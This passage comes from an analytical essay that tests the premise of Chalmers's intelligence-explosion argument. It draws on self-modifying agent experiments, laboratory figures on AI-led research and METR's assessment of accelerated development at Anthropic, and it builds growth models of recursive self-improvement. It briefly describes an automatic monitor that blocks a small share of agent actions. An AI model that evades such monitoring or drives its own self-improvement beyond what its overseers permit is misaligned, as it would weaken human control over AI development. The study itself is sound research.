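How much a better harness helps can depend on the model inside it. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent in the original harness. But their best Polyglot agent, which had been developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. A successor's advantage over its builder may therefore nearly disappear when someone replaces the model they share.

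A new harness formally creates a new agent, but claim 5 requires enough improvement to reach AI++. None of these five systems changes the underlying model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits what their agents can do. Wang and colleagues suggest extending self-modification to the weights, which RSI-Env allowed.

The lineages are also shorter than those the argument depends on. Eighty iterations produce at most 80 new agents, and these are spread over many branches, so they do not form 80 successive generations. The DGM's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent, a factor of 2.5. That takes about ten successive gains of 10 per cent, while a hundredfold increase takes 49. A benchmark score that starts at 20 per cent cannot rise a hundredfold, so these benchmarks could not record such an increase. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open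 whether a longer run would keep improving. Progress slowed early when the first agent made every edit, but that version could not benefit from better builders.

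## Who is the builder when people and many AI agents share the work?

When a laboratory builds a new model, researchers decide what to try, copies of an existing model write and run much of the code, and the result also depends on processors and data, so no single policy is the builder. The work was shared even in the experiments with self-editing agents, where people designed the search and, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model proposed each improvement. To apply the restated premise to such a case, we can either score the whole laboratory as one agent or score only the model and count everything else, including the people, as its resources.

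### The laboratory as one agent

Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent does not restrict what is inside it. We can therefore treat a whole laboratory as one agent, whose observations are whatever comes in (processors, published papers, customers' messages) and whose actions are whatever goes out. Conversations between staff and models are part of the laboratory's internal calculation. If everything inside follows fixed rules or fixed probabilities, the laboratory reduces to one policy, as a chain of self-modifying policies does, and has a value of Υ.

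Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If they all ran the same model in the same harness, they would all have the same policy and the same Υ but different histories. A group of copies could still have a different policy from a single copy, for example if ten copies each drafted an answer and the group sent out only the best one.

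What counts as part of the agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Anthropic passes every action by these agents through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in August. The monitor is part of the environment if we treat a single AI as the agent, but part of the policy if we treat the whole laboratory as the agent.

A laboratory that replaces its model with a better one still follows the same policy, just as a person does when learning, so its Υ does not rise. We get a series of scores only if we treat the laboratory as a new agent at each date, for example in January with one model and in December with the next. "AI+ will build AI++" then means that a laboratory that outscores every individual person will turn itself into one that scores far higher.

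This version differs greatly from Chalmers's argument. Several hundred specialists with ordinary computers may already outscore any individual, so a laboratory could pass the threshold for AI+ without any AI. Its score could also rise over a year because it hired better researchers or opened a data centre. Scoring the laboratory is a reasonable way to study how fast AI development is going, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* takes the whole research system as its unit for that purpose. But we can't determine from the laboratory's score whether AI is responsible for the progress.

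### The model as the builder

A model's building capacity is the highest score among the agents it can create. If we score only the model, the people around it affect this capacity. Good researchers can build good models without help, so even a useless model would seem to have a high building capacity in a good laboratory. We therefore have to compare what the laboratory can build with and without the model.

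Suppose that a model M₁ scores 0.45, and that the best successor the laboratory can build scores as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Who does the research | Present processors | Twice as many processors |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| People with M₁ | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The laboratory uses M₁, doubles its processors and builds M₂, which scores 0.60. M₂ scores a third more than M₁, but this is not strong support for the premise, because people alone would have reached 0.57 with the same processors. M₁ contributed only 0.03, and without the extra processors it would have contributed 0.02. M₁'s contribution depends on what else the laboratory has, so no single figure describes its share of the improvement.

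The laboratory could test the proportionality premise by replacing M₁ with M₂ and keeping the people and processors the same. M₂ scores a third more than M₁, so strict tracking requires that the laboratory can then build a model that scores at least 0.80. If it can reach only 0.62, strict tracking has failed, even though scores are still rising. In practice the laboratory would probably also buy more processors. If its next model then scored 0.70, the failure would be harder to see.

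OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows why we cannot identify the builder from improving scores alone. In its simplified account of AI development, a company builds a large computer, trains a model on it to predict a large body of data, and then uses other techniques to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI proposes comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. A larger computer could produce this improvement even if no model helped build the next.

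People can also limit the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude now writes code faster than people can check it. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If people do a fifth of the work at their old speed, development can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The premise would then fail after a few generations, however intelligent the models were, unless AI could take over the remaining fifth.

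Perhaps nobody in a large laboratory knows everything about the model it builds, and Alexander's theorem allows a child to outrank several parents when none of them knows all of the child's code. But if some of the parents are people, a better child is not necessarily evidence that AI can build better AI.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research and development is done by AI. The company's index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains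 that such a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured was at level 5. Anthropic produced these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

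The 26 per cent is a share of the work, which may differ greatly from AI's share of the improvement. If a new model's largest gain came from one researcher's idea, AI could have led most of the tasks and still contributed little to that gain. AI's share of the improvement could also be more than a quarter. A person supervises the work that Claude leads, so even there the builder is Claude together with its supervisor.

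In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks while people direct it and set the priorities. This resembles the RSI-Env runs in which the Improver received a goal, rather than those in which it chose what to improve itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

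### How much faster development has become

A more direct test is whether models improve faster when AI does more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks show what a system can do, but that measuring how much it speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies.

A faster rise in scores also doesn't show what caused it. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw its models' scores rising more steeply but credited human research. The summary also points out that such a slope is backward-looking. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so the model's own contribution to research can appear only in the scores of later models.

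Anthropic has published its own estimates. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, but that figure measures how much faster Anthropic's models were improving overall, whatever the cause.

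The first detailed outside check came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included newer, unreleased models.

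*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are only a small part of what Υ covers.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level. This is compatible with the Opus 5.5 card, since 1.8 times is less than a doubling attributable to AI. The estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on the difference between 1.8 and 2.

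METR is also confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. But computing power was already growing steadily before October 2025, and that growth may still account for much of the difference between one model and the next. In the invented example, this would be the gain from 0.52 to 0.60.

Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The evidence therefore suggests that people with a better model build successors faster, but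 not yet that the model could build them without people.

Others can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

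Anthropic's summary of its own estimates is also in some doubt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

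### From faster workers to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its employees do. Experiments still take time, and some of the extra work may be of little use.

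Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than it had observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about fortyfold. If the twelvefold gain were real, progress would have more than doubled on the first two estimates but not on Anthropic's.

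AI could also speed up research substantially before automating it fully, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. In that period the builder is a mixture of people and AI, so the premise that one AI builds the next is inaccurate.

### Growth models

Economists often study research without deciding who made each discovery. They relate the total amount of research labour to the rate of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains how recent work applies this method to AI. It starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

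rate of progress = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The positive number β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easier ones run out.

Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people, and let A be its computational efficiency, the amount of research labour it provides per unit of computing power. With computing power C, the total labour is L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

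rate of progress = c · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Better AI now also adds research labour. If C stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last only if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so the exponent of A is 1.2. Each doubling then takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, even infinitely many doublings take only about 7.7 years in total. In the equation, A reaches infinity at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and there is no singularity.

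The condition that λ exceeds β plays a similar role to proportionality in Chalmers's argument, because it determines whether the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of further gains. But A doesn't measure intelligence. If A doubles because the same policy needs half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many copies, each with the same Υ as before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. It adds that the model may give a lower limit on what could happen, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Even unlimited efficiency might not be enough for AI++, because current training methods may not work well on tasks where no program can check the answers.

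### The time each generation takes

The equations above treat progress as continuous, but a new model has to exist before it can help to build another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore returns to a series of generations and gives each one a duration. Let Aₙ be capability after n generations and Tₙ the time that generation n takes. There is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

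- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Aₙ eventually exceeds every number.

The first condition is necessary because a finite number of generations can add only a finite amount to A. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then work twice as fast on the new machines. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every generation took at least a month, there could be no singularity, however much each one gained.

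A minimum of this kind seems likely. The paper notes that some improvements, such as changing a harness, take seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest loops would probably run out of gains if nothing else changed. Experiments that rewrite a harness around a fixed model also suggest this. The paper expects growth to speed up while AI shortens each generation, continue at a steady percentage rate, and then level off.

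Υ cannot exceed 1, so it can never meet the second condition. Other measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if a system's error rate falls to zero at some date, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Hutter's rescaled chess scores have the same property.

However, Chalmers does not need a singularity to reach AI++, only a finite number of generations, such as the 49 gains of 10 per cent that make a hundredfold increase on a scale without a ceiling. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, all 49 take about 9.9 years. If no generation can take less than a month, they take about 11.3 years. The minimum rules out the singularity but delays the hundredfold increase by less than a year and a half. The premise depends more on whether the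 gains continue through all 49 generations, which the generation times do not guarantee.

Measurements over a short period cannot settle this either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on its whole future course. If monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent continued in the same pattern, capability would stay finite at every date, although the early figures may look like the start of a singularity. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers about a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The Forethought paper suggests requiring laboratories to report how long their generations take, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
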